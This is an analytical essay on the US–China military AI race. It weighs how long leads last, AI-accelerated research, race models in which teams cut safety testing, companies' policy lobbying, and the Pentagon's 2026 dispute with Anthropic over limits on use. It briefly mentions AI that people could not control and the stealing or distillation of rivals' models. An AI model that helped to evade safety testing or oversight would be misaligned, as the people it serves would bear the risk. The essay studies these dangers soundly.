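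*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones that take turns at the front. Z.AI and Moonshot could both fall behind while another company, perhaps with more Huawei chips, closed the gap, so one or two delayed releases would not settle how long a lead lasts.

### When a six-month lead disappears

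By the formula given earlier, a six-month lead in models disappears if American forces need 18 months to put a model to use and the PLA needs 12. If an American company released a model in January 2027 and a Chinese company matched it that July, both forces would begin using their models in July 2028.

The table varies this example, with all figures in months. The two delays are assumptions, and the Chinese one is especially uncertain.

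| Case | Lead in models | American delay | Chinese delay | Lead in the field |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting example | 6 | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Low estimate of the lead | 4 | 18 | 12 | −2 |
| High estimate of the lead | 9 | 18 | 12 | 3 |
| Controls double the lead | 12 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| American forces halve their delay | 6 | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| Chinese forces are slower than assumed | 6 | 18 | 24 | 12 |

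Halving the American delay in fielding AI would gain nine months, compared with six from doubling the lead in models. The Pentagon could also do this largely on its own. The PLA's short contracts suggest that it can get prototypes quickly, but it must still train units to use them, and many of its tenders exclude companies less than three years old. If the PLA's actual delay is two years, the United States could have a comfortable lead in the field without hurrying its laboratories.

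Whether a lead is long enough also depends on how long the war lasts. A three-month lead would have covered all of the 38-day American campaign against Iran but only a small part of the war in Ukraine, where each side has had years to copy the other.

### The case that a short lead could be decisive

Those who think a short lead could be decisive object that this arithmetic counts every month of progress as equal. If AI takes over much of the work of improving AI, a six-month lead could put one country as far ahead as a lead of several years does now.

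This has already happened on a small scale. According to Epoch AI, models without reasoning (the ability to work through a problem in steps before answering) improved by 6 points a year. Since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year. If China stayed seven months behind, the gap in ability would therefore grow from 3.5 points at the old pace to about 8 at the new one.

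If an American laboratory is six months ahead when it builds a model that makes its research four times as fast, it will complete 24 months of progress at the old pace before its rival reaches the same point. The rival then speeds up too and remains six months behind by the calendar, but the gap in ability is now four times as large. If research were six times as fast, a six-month lead would equal three years of progress at the old pace, the gap that Amodei compared to Marines facing medieval swordsmen.

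The argument is coherent and does not require certainty, since a government might reasonably spend a good deal to avoid even a 10% chance of being that far behind. But it rests on several assumptions.

AI must speed up the whole of research, not only the parts that consist of writing code. If researchers still have to wait weeks for a large training run, faster coding will help less than it seems. (If computing power is the limit, the case for chip controls becomes stronger, because the country with more chips can run more AI researchers.)

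For the lead to last, the rival must also be unable to copy the results. The faster the leader's models improve, the more a rival gains by stealing them or by training its own models on their outputs, which is called distillation. The leader might have to keep its best models from the public and guard them far more closely than companies do now, which would limit the commercial income that funds the race.

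The armed forces then have to put the new ability to use before the rival catches up. If the United States led by six months but its forces took 18 months to adopt a new model, the rival would have an equally good model a year before American forces could use theirs. Faster research does not by itself shorten the time needed to build a missile factory or train a brigade. Cyber operations are the main exception, since an intelligence agency might use a new model within weeks, perhaps to disrupt the rival's laboratories. A decisive lead would therefore most plausibly come from cyber operations rather than from drones or tanks.

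Finally, the leader must have some way to turn a temporary advantage into a lasting one. Andrew Lohn argued in a September 2026 report for CSET that winning the AI race does not guarantee a military benefit without a "theory of victory" that connects the technology to a result. The American government would have to use its six-month lead to cripple China's AI programme or force Beijing to accept limits on it. But China has nuclear weapons, which would still work if its AI models were three years out of date, and its leaders might consider using them if they believed they were about to lose the ability to defend themselves.

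## Weighing what racing costs in safety and stability

A government that believes a rival is about to pull decisively ahead has reasons to test its own systems less, to hand more decisions to machines, and perhaps to attack before it is too late. Comparing leads and delays leaves out these risks. The cost claim, the last of the five, is that they harm a country's security less than the lead helps it. Hegseth made this claim when he ranked slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Nobody has good figures for these risks, but researchers have worked out in some detail how they would arise.

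### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, one state's steps to protect itself make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind. The political scientist Robert Jervis described the idea in 1978. Suppose one country gives its warships software that shoots down missiles within a second. Its rival, which relied on those missiles to deter an attack, builds more of them and lets software decide when to launch. Both countries have spent money, neither is safer, and people on both sides have less time to stop a mistake.

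Paul Scharre applied the idea to military AI in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021). He recalls Robert Work asking in 2016, while running the Third Offset, how the United States should respond if its competitors' "Terminators" turned out to decide faster than people, "even if they're bad". Each side might automate a little more to keep up, until neither could control the pace. Something like this has happened in financial markets, where programs that trade in milliseconds have contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast, but nobody has the authority to halt a war that way.

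Arming can still be the right choice, even when a country knows its rival will follow. Scharre cites the political scientist Charles Glaser's point that making a rival less secure can be useful, for instance if it deters an attack. The harm comes from how the rival responds, and sometimes both countries end up worse off. Germany developed poison gas in the First World War partly because it feared French work on the same weapon, and soldiers on both sides suffered for little military gain.

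### Is it an arms race?

In 2021 Scharre argued that competition in military AI was a security dilemma but not an arms race in the strict sense. He used Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires the military spending of two comparable rivals to grow abnormally fast because of their rivalry. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and arms-race growth at more than 10% and sometimes as much as 25%. The United States spent about $5 billion on military AI research in 2020, or 0.7% of its defence budget.

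The same test gives a less comfortable answer today. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that the Pentagon requested $1.5 trillion in April, 42% more than this year's budget. The request included $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the successor to Replicator, which had received $225.9 million the year before. This 240-fold increase is partly due to the Pentagon gathering all its unmanned programmes under the group, according to Task & Purpose. A fairer comparison, from DefenseScoop (2026), is $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and related logistics against $13.4 billion sought for autonomous systems a year earlier. AI and joint command and control would receive another $58.5 billion, according to MeriTalk, or about 4% of the total request.

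A fourfold increase is abnormal, but it was only a request, and Breaking Defense (2026) reported that most of the drone money depended on Congress passing a separate budget bill. Wallace's definition also requires the rival's spending to surge at the same time, which American figures don't measure. The label "arms race" is easier to defend than it was in 2021, but it is still unproven.

### Why armies skimp on testing

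Whether or not the competition is called an arms race, Scharre fears a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which each side fields AI before testing it properly because it expects the other to do the same. His main example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under pressure to stay on schedule, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow around the rotors. In April 2000 that airflow caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The programme's manager later said that "meeting a funding deadline was more important" than finishing the tests.

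The Osprey is good evidence that armed forces cut tests under pressure, but that pressure came from a budget, not from competition with Russia or China. A race would add to pressures that already exist. Slow adoption does not protect against hasty testing either. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from first idea to first operational deployment, yet the Pentagon put it into production before its first test flight.

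Commanders have a strong reason to want weapons that work, as Scharre acknowledges. If a drone crashes on launch, only its owner suffers. Commanders have less reason to worry about failures that harm other people or happen rarely. A model that behaves well through a year of exercises but badly in one crisis would give its owner little warning, and skipping the tests most likely to expose the problem would seem sensible.

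### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far several teams would cut safety in a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

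Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, a team that makes a small cut to its safety raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by *μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The same cut adds risk in the 1/*n* of cases that the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1.

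With two teams, *μ* = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, each team chooses *s* = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it rises to 80%. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, the chance falls to zero. If the two teams' enmity stays at 1 but *μ* is 1.5, the chance is 25%, because skill matters more and teams gain less by skipping precautions.

Surprisingly, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the two bitter rivals learn each other's capabilities, because a leader who sees a competitor close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead.

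The model assumes one winner, one prize and no second round. It therefore fits much better with the feared scenario of a self-improving AI that decides the whole contest than with drones, which armies improve every few weeks and whose failures mostly hurt their owners. Armstrong and colleagues also treat safety work only as a delay, although some testing improves the product.

### A simpler game for two countries

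A game with only two choices makes the trap easier to see. As before, winning is worth 1, losing 1 − *e*, and disaster 0. The other numbers are invented. If both countries are careful, each wins half the time, and the winner's AI carries a 5% risk of disaster. If only one cuts corners, it wins 70% of the time, and its AI carries a 20% risk. If both cut corners, each wins half the time, and the winner's AI carries a 20% risk.

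When both countries are careful, each gets 0.95 × (1 − *e*/2) from the race. A country that cuts corners alone gets 0.7 × 0.8 from the races it wins and 0.3 × 0.95 × (1 − *e*) from those it loses. The table shows the results for three levels of enmity.

| Choices | Your chance of winning | Risk of disaster | Value to you, *e* = 0.2 | *e* = 0.4 | *e* = 0.8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Both careful | 50% | 5% | 0.855 | 0.760 | 0.570 |
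| Only you cut corners | 70% | 15.5% | 0.788 | 0.731 | 0.617 |
| Only your rival cuts corners | 30% | 15.5% | 0.733 | 0.621 | 0.397 |
| Both cut corners | 50% | 20% | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.480 |

At an enmity level of *e* = 0.8, a country does better by cutting corners whatever its rival does. It gets 0.617 rather than 0.570 against a careful rival, and 0.480 rather than 0.397 against a careless one. Both countries therefore cut corners and get 0.480 each, although each would get 0.570 if both were careful. The same is true whenever *e* is above about 0.55. Below about 0.28, a country always does better by being careful. Between those values, cutting corners is better only if the rival does it too, so each country's choice depends on what it expects of the other. At every level of enmity, both countries do better when both are careful than when both cut corners.

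AI companies already describe themselves as in that middle position. In an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a policy allowing it to relax its safeguards if others did. He adds that companies once held back some finished models for many months, whereas outside testers now typically get days or weeks. He attributes the change partly to better procedures and partly to competition.

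The military framing raises *e*. A company whose competitor releases a better chatbot loses customers but can survive. A government told that the loser will resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines will put *e* close to 1. Officials who use such language to win support for careful development may therefore make careless development more likely, in their own country and in the rival's. But *e* may really be high. If a rival would use its victory to dominate everyone else, softer language would only hide the problem.

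The game also provides the best argument that restraint by one side adds little safety and greatly lowers that side's chance of winning. At *e* = 0.8, a country that stays careful while its rival cuts corners reduces the risk of disaster only from 20% to 15.5%, and its chance of winning falls from 50% to 30%.

### How much time safety takes

These results depend on how much speed a country gains by cutting corners. If cutting corners raised the chance of winning only from 50% to 55%, it would never be worthwhile in this game, even at *e* = 1. Whether safety rules delay a laboratory by six months or two weeks is therefore a central question, and Abiri has assembled much of the evidence on it.

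Abiri attacks what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that developing AI a month sooner matters more to national security than any harm oversight could prevent. He says it rests on three assumptions: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow development enough to matter, and that reaching the frontier first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away.

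The record since 2023 mostly supports him on lasting leads. A lead of around six months is short, but it could still be decisive if AI greatly speeds up AI research.

Abiri's evidence that rules impose little burden is much weaker. He cites Cohen and Tubb (2018), *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness*, for the claim that 58 studies show environmental rules consistently driving innovation. Cohen and Tubb analysed 103 publications, and staff of the US International Trade Commission interpreted their result as ambiguous in a briefing. Abiri may have had another study in mind. He also offers a survey of investors as early evidence about AI rules, but the 57% who said that clear regulation would drive growth were talking about digital assets. Finally, he cites IBM, which cut the time needed to clear data for use by about 60% after adopting common standards,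 but this saving concerns paperwork, not the testing of dangerous abilities.

Two of Abiri's examples can also support his opponents. The US Food and Drug Administration cut its median review of new drugs from 26.6 months to 9.9 after a 1992 law let it charge companies fees. A well-funded regulator can evidently work much faster, but a 9.9-month review would still last longer than the American lead in AI. China's mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot by about six months. Abiri mentions this to show that China regulates AI too, which is a fair reply to anyone who thinks only Americans face rules. But the delay also shows that a safety rule can take as much time as the United States has to spare.

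He writes that most later Chinese models cleared the process within weeks, once companies knew what to file. This suggests that a new rule may delay releases by months at first, but only by weeks after regulators and companies have had practice. A government worried about delay could pay for more reviewers before deciding that it has to give up reviews.

Abiri is more persuasive on the assumption about security. He warns that weaker rules would help attackers with cyberattacks and disinformation now and with biological weapons later, and might eventually leave people with AI they cannot control. Some of the safeguards he has in mind would not slow AI development. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, burdens the companies that make DNA but would not delay the training of a model, so an official who wants to win the race has no reason to oppose it. Safety conflicts with speed only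 when a measure holds up a release or uses up scarce researchers and computing power. This conflict is narrower than Abiri's opponents or his own title, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, would suggest.

### Lower standards for what counts as safe

Racing can also change the standard a system has to meet. Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and their allies use talk of a race with China to replace safety engineering standards with weaker ones.

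Safety engineers start from a threshold, the level of risk above which somebody must act. The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr proposed a threshold for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. Engineers also sort protective systems into four grades by how often they fail when needed. A system in the lowest grade may fail 1 to 10% of the time, and one in the highest may fail 0.001 to 0.01% of the time.

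Starr did this work during an arms race with the Soviet Union, and he thought that in a democracy engineers should calculate the risks and society should decide how much risk to accept. Khlaaf and West object that AI companies now do the calculating and the deciding. They also accuse the companies of using engineering terms without their meaning. In engineering, a "safety case" is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Aviation regulators, for example, certify a specific aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. On this view, a chatbot's high score on general tests is almost no help in deciding whether an army should use it to help choose targets.

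Examples from Gaza show what can go wrong. Israeli forces used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations, although such models were known to be poor at Arabic. Another program used mobile phone signals to estimate how many civilians were near a target, so it missed children without phones and anyone whose battery had run out. These errors accumulate. If a translation, an identification and a count of civilians were each right 90% of the time, and their errors were independent, all three would be right only about 73% of the time.

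Khlaaf and West argue convincingly that an army must test a system for the job it will do. Their case against using human performance as a yardstick is weaker. They reject it because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people, which is a good argument for extra tests, but in targeting, people are the alternative. The human analysts who identified 84% of objects correctly in the Maven tests would also miss the lowest engineering grade if identification were treated as a protective system. A commander has to know whether people, software or both together would kill fewer civilians, which a fixed threshold cannot show.

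Khlaaf and West's comparison with the Cold War also makes its safety standards look better than they were. Starr's limits were for power stations. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, cite the political scientist Scott Sagan's account of how the US Air Force rushed its Minuteman missiles onto alert at a base in Montana. The base had one working launch centre and no coded locks on the missiles, so a single crew could physically have launched them without permission. People who feared the Soviet Union did not always keep safety standards high, which is a further reason to take Khlaaf and West's warning seriously.

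### How smaller wars may feed the race

Great powers also react to wars they aren't fighting. Kempkey and colleagues studied how conflicts such as the one in Ukraine might make a war between great powers more likely, and one of the ways they describe involves military AI.

They think such wars almost certainly speed up the development and spread of the technology. Ukraine's Avengers software flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week in drone video. China supplies an estimated 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and Iran uses what it learns from its Shahed drones in Ukraine to improve the weapons it gives to the Houthis and Hezbollah. Other armed forces see what works and move money into autonomous weapons and defences against them.

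Kempkey and colleagues are far less sure that this leads to war between great powers. It might if AI favoured attackers, and so rewarded striking first, or if it left leaders too little time to think. Arms races between established rivals also tend to precede wars, but this may be because rivals arm when they expect a war. However, cheap drones have made armoured assaults in Ukraine extremely expensive, which favours the defender and should make attacks less tempting. Also, none of the Cold War's dozens of proxy wars turned into a direct war between the superpowers.

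The researchers attribute that record to crisis management under constant strain. Between 1977 and 1984, American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms, nearly three a week, and each time somebody had to rule out an attack. Software that left less time for such checks would remove one of the things that kept the peace, while better warning software might strengthen it. The researchers judge the added risk of great-power war to be "plausible but uncertain and possibly modest". They estimated the direction of the effect but not its size, so nobody can use their work to calculate whether a lead is worth having.

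### The case that speed could steady relations

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in the same collection as Brundage that the greatest danger lies in the long wait for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which she defines as a system that can reason, learn and plan across many fields. During this wait, no government knows how close its rivals are to AGI. Analysts could count Soviet missiles, but progress in AI is hidden in code, data and private computers. A government that cannot see what its rival has will assume the worst and may decide to strike before it faces a stronger enemy. Kreps compares this with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union, each unsure of the other, went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

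Faster development would bring AGI sooner, and Kreps expects that leaders could then use it to forecast how a rival government would view a blockade or how sanctions would affect both economies. Rival governments could keep their own systems but agree on common ways to test them. If both sides then forecast similar dangers from a move, each would be less likely to misread the other.

Kreps makes a serious argument for countries to move "quickly but thoughtfully". Nothing in her essay favours dropping tests, since she assumes that governments can observe each other's progress through published test results and the amount of computing power in use. She concedes that a country that discloses its progress may lose out to one that hides it, and that China might prefer secrecy.

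Her case for openness also conflicts with the race model, in which knowing a rival's capabilities makes disaster more likely. Both effects could be real, since a government may panic if it doesn't know what its rival can do, and the country in the lead may skip a safety test if it knows a rival is close behind. Countries might reduce both dangers by revealing more about their safeguards than about their exact capabilities, though the same evaluation scores often reveal both.

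Much also depends on how long the wait will be. Kreps assumed in 2025 that AGI was 15 to 30 years away, in which case going faster might remove a decade of uncertainty. Brundage expected that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable task that people do on computers, better and more cheaply. If he is closer to the truth, going faster would remove only a few months of uncertainty and sacrifice tests that matter more than ever. The models' forecasts would also have to improve. In the CSIS benchmark described earlier, models often gave different answers when asked the same crisis question again.

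### The danger of a better-armed rival

Those who put speed first also argue that falling behind can be catastrophic, an argument that doesn't depend on AI promoting peace. Scharre, despite his doubts about arms races, provides some of the supporting history. In 1790 China had roughly a third of the world's manufacturing. By 1900 it had 6% and Europe had 62%, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80% of the world's land. For China in 1830, falling behind in industry was a greater danger than unsafe steam engines.

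The political scientist A.F.K. Organski, whom Abiri cites as a source of this thinking, argued that clear superiority keeps the peace, because the stronger side can get what it wants without fighting and the weaker side would be foolish to fight. A supporter of racing can add that a Chinese accident may harm everyone anyway, so the United States may as well have the better weapons.

This argument shows that a large, lasting gap would be dangerous, but it is less clear that spending a few weeks on testing would create one. Europe's advantage came from industrialising whole economies over several generations, which is more like the slow spread of electricity than a race to release the next model.

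Nuclear weapons also limit what a country can do with an advantage in AI. In another essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that even a country with far superior AI could not be sure that a first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power would succeed. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its computers off outside networks, and the attacker could never rehearse the whole operation. If the United States fell behind, it would therefore be in much less danger of invasion than nineteenth-century China was, though it could still lose influence, or a war over someone else's territory. Countries with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally have more to fear, but hardly any of them could lead the world in AI whatever rules they adopted.

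Fearon's reasoning protects a country only if its rival's leaders accept it. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, notes that governments act on what they think a technology can do. If Beijing came to believe, even wrongly, that American AI would soon be able to disarm China, it might attack the data centers or their power supply while it still could. American officials who promise an unbeatable lead give Beijing a reason to attack.

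## Checking who gains from the argument

The promise of an unbeatable AI lead may alarm the Chinese government, but it also helps US government departments secure funding and companies get permits. Some critics therefore see military need as a pretext that companies use to develop AI faster and under fewer rules.

A speaker's interest in a claim is a reason to check it, but doesn't prove it false. Suppose you think a certain military danger is as likely to be real as not, and that a company selling the remedy would warn of it 95% of the time if it were real and 90% of the time if it were not. Hearing the warning should raise your estimate from 50% to about 51%. The warning provides almost no evidence of the danger, but it gives you no reason to lower your estimate. A speaker who stood to lose by the warning might give it 60% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it were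 not, and then your estimate should rise to about 86%. This is why it helps to look for requests that would go against a company's interests.

### What the companies asked for in 2025

In early 2025 the White House invited suggestions for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI (2025), Google (2025) and Anthropic (2025) all presented their proposals as ways to keep the United States ahead.

| Subject | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
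|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | Relief for companies that join a voluntary federal partnership | Federal law to override state rules on frontier models | No request |
| Copyright | Protect training on copyrighted work | Much the same, plus changes to privacy and patent rules | No request |
| Energy | Faster permits, perhaps with a national security waiver of environmental review | Faster permits and better transmission | 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 |
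| Chip exports | No caps on computing power for friendly countries | Lighter burdens on American cloud companies | Tighter controls, including on a chip made for China |
| Model testing | Voluntary | Standards developed with industry | Government tests for national security risks |
| Defence work | Models trained on classified data, faster clearances | Faster approvals, several suppliers | Faster purchasing |

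Only the last row is about equipping the armed forces. The rows on chips and testing also concern security, but those on state law, copyright and energy are mainly about civilian matters.

OpenAI stretched the argument furthest on copyright. It called fair use, the American doctrine that allows some use of protected work without permission, "a matter of national security" for AI. If Chinese developers could train on everything and American ones could not, it wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". The argument has some merit, because a model trained on less data may well be worse. But OpenAI would want the same protection even if China had no AI industry, since The New York Times has sued it and Microsoft for infringement, which both companies deny. The protection is also much broader than the security concern requires. Congress could exempt only models built for the armed forces, or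 let companies train on protected work and pay for it. Google justified its similar request mostly by the benefits to science and innovation, so it is harder to accuse Google of using defense as a pretext.

On state law, OpenAI counted 781 AI bills introduced that year and warned that such laws could "undermine our national security" because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than Chinese ones. Complying with fifty sets of rules would be a real burden, although most bills never become law. A single federal standard would remove that burden, but OpenAI instead proposed a voluntary partnership, which would leave companies with fewer binding rules. Abiri recounts that supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation made a similar case in Congress in 2025, warning that the country would otherwise lose the arms race to China. The House passed the moratorium,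 but it did not become law.

The energy requests are harder to judge. Anthropic expected that training a single frontier model would need about five gigawatts by 2027, and the Pentagon is short of computing power. But most new data centers will serve civilian customers, and none of the three companies proposed limiting faster permits to data centers that reserve capacity for the armed forces. OpenAI also suggested using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put some orders ahead of others, to get transformers and gas turbines to data centers sooner. A power company might then have to wait longer to replace a failed transformer, and that delay would also harm security.

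Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all cited national security in discussing the Biden administration's rule on chip exports, but they wanted different things. Google, which sells cloud computing abroad, wanted the rule to burden cloud companies less. OpenAI, which was looking for foreign customers, wanted more countries in the most favoured group. Buyers in many countries needed no licence for fewer than 1,700 chips, worth about $40 million, and Anthropic wanted the government to consider lowering that threshold. Anthropic does not sell chips, and tighter controls would hold back its Chinese competitors. Each position suited the company that took it, so the choice between them has to rest on evidence about smuggling and Chinese progress.

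The requests with the clearest military purpose are among the better supported. OpenAI wanted the government to pay for models trained on classified data to do jobs with no commercial market, such as some nuclear tasks. It also complained that federal security approval took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the commercial sector. Faster approval would bring OpenAI revenue, but it would also reduce the risk that an American lead disappears before the armed forces can use it.

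Anthropic came closest to asking for something against its own interest when it wrote that, if evidence showed critical national security risks, the law should require "developers like Anthropic" to test for them. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), it praised the plan's faster permits but called for strict export controls and transparency standards for developers. Jon Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, suspects a motive here too, because safety rules make it harder for newcomers to compete with established companies. Safety rules can have that effect, but if asking for fewer rules and asking for more rules both count as evidence of self-interest, no request could count against the charge. A better check is to ask whom the rules would burden. Tests that apply only to the most powerful models would fall mainly on the few companies able to build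 them, including Anthropic.

### From limits on military work to defence contracts

Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons in 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven. OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company removed that phrase but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons. In November 2024, Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and their contractors, and Anthropic agreed to supply Claude through Palantir. The following month, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril to defend against drones.

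Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025. Its executives explained the change partly by citing a global competition for AI leadership, which they thought democracies should win. So they used the dual-use argument to loosen the company's rules as well as the government's. By that July the Pentagon had awarded OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Sam Biddle's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes close ties between the military and all four companies, based on records that The Intercept sued to obtain.

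Pentagon contracts alone give AI companies little reason to promote a race. OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025, so even if it had earned the full $200 million from its contract that year, this would have been about 1.5% of its revenue. Permits, copyright and state law affect the whole business, so if companies do exaggerate the military case, they probably have more to gain from civilian policy than from the contracts.

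A company may also be sincere when it changes its policy. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 persuaded many people that democracies needed better weapons, and a company may reasonably decide that a rule it wrote in peacetime no longer makes sense. But the companies changed their rules at about the time their models became good enough for armed forces to want, so it is hard to tell conviction from commercial interest.

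### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Before 2026 Anthropic was the only AI company with clearance for confidential military use, DW reports. It had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion. Those limits conflicted with Hegseth's January 2026 order that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave the company three days to accept similar wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

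Trump then ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered its products removed from Pentagon systems within 180 days (by 2 September). The United States had attacked Iran on 28 February, so American forces were using Claude in Maven to prepare strikes while their leaders were arranging to remove it.

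Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws to designate it a supply chain risk, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. In late March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked one designation. She said the government could stop using Claude but appeared to be punishing the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington let the other designation stand while the case continued. According to MeriTalk, this meant Anthropic could not have Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies, and contractors could use Claude for anything except their work for the Pentagon.

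In mid-July the Air Force told many of the largest contractors to remove Anthropic's products from the software for their weapons and control systems by 1 September or risk losing all their business with the Pentagon. Within a month the contractors heard that they could ignore the instruction for now, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it*. The NSA kept using Mythos throughout. But the Pentagon continued working to replace Claude, and in September *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the replacement was nearly complete for classified work.

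The courts have disagreed about the designations. On 27 August Lin ruled the first one unlawful. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she noted the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which did not fit a "genuine fear" of sabotage. She left the department free to choose another supplier. On 25 September the Washington court upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. Constantin's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that Anthropic then asked the full court to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit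 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) argued that the court probably would.

The dispute is evidence against the simplest form of the pretext charge, because a company that cared about national security only as a way to escape rules would not have given up military business to keep two rules of its own. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars. That figure needs checking too, since the company is suing over its losses, but the refusal was clearly expensive. The refusal doesn't show that Anthropic is right about chip exports or power plants. The company may also have expected it to please employees and some customers.

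Anthropic gives a different reason for each of its two limits. It says AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, an objection that better models and tests could remove. It opposes mass domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, and a more accurate model would not change that objection.

The company's own advocacy had also strengthened the case against it. In March 2025 it urged the government to treat powerful AI as "a critical national asset". If a supplier refuses a lawful use, a government that believes this can readily reply that no private company should decide how the country uses such an asset. A firm can support national leadership in AI and still set limits on how its product is used, but those limits become harder to defend the more decisive it says the product is.

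The government's conduct is also hard to reconcile with its own argument. If the best models decide wars, the government gave up a lot by banning a leading supplier in the week the Iran war began. The Pentagon replies that it never lost access to advanced AI. One official said it had recently put a version of Google's Gemini into use within four days of its commercial release. If so, suppliers may be fairly interchangeable for ordinary staff work, and the military gains little from any one company's lead. The NSA's insistence on keeping Mythos suggests that suppliers are less interchangeable for cyber operations.

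### Critics of the race story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, has criticised race rhetoric since at least 2018, when he and Stephen Cave distinguished the dangers of talking about an AI race, of running one, and of somebody winning it. They argued that talk alone can do harm because it makes governments less willing to cooperate or to consult widely about how to use AI. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a paper from May 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes the story that the United States and China are racing towards a decisive form of AI. He thinks the evidence that China was running such a race was thin, and fears that Americans could bring one about by insisting that it is already under way.

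The evidence for Ó hÉigeartaigh's reading is mixed. The long passages on factories and hospitals in China's 2017 plan support it. The plan's goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 fits less well, and DeepSeek's founder has openly said that he is aiming for artificial general intelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning about self-fulfilling rhetoric holds up better, because it depends only on Beijing listening to what Americans say.

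In their paper published by the AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of technology companies, Khlaaf and West object to AI companies deciding for the public how much risk is acceptable. They think the industry's lobbying gives it far more influence than American science advisers have traditionally had. They also point out that military safety standards can set precedents for civilian systems, so a weak test for a targeting program might eventually lower the standard for hospital software.

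Khlaaf and West show that the companies benefit from talk of an arms race, but not that the companies disbelieve it. Their account of companies pressing unready AI on the military also does not fully fit the events of February 2026, when the defense secretary was demanding fewer limits and a company was telling him that its product was too unreliable for autonomous weapons. Their worry about democracy still applies, because the defense secretary and the company's chief executive negotiated over the limits until they fell out, and Congress did not settle the question.

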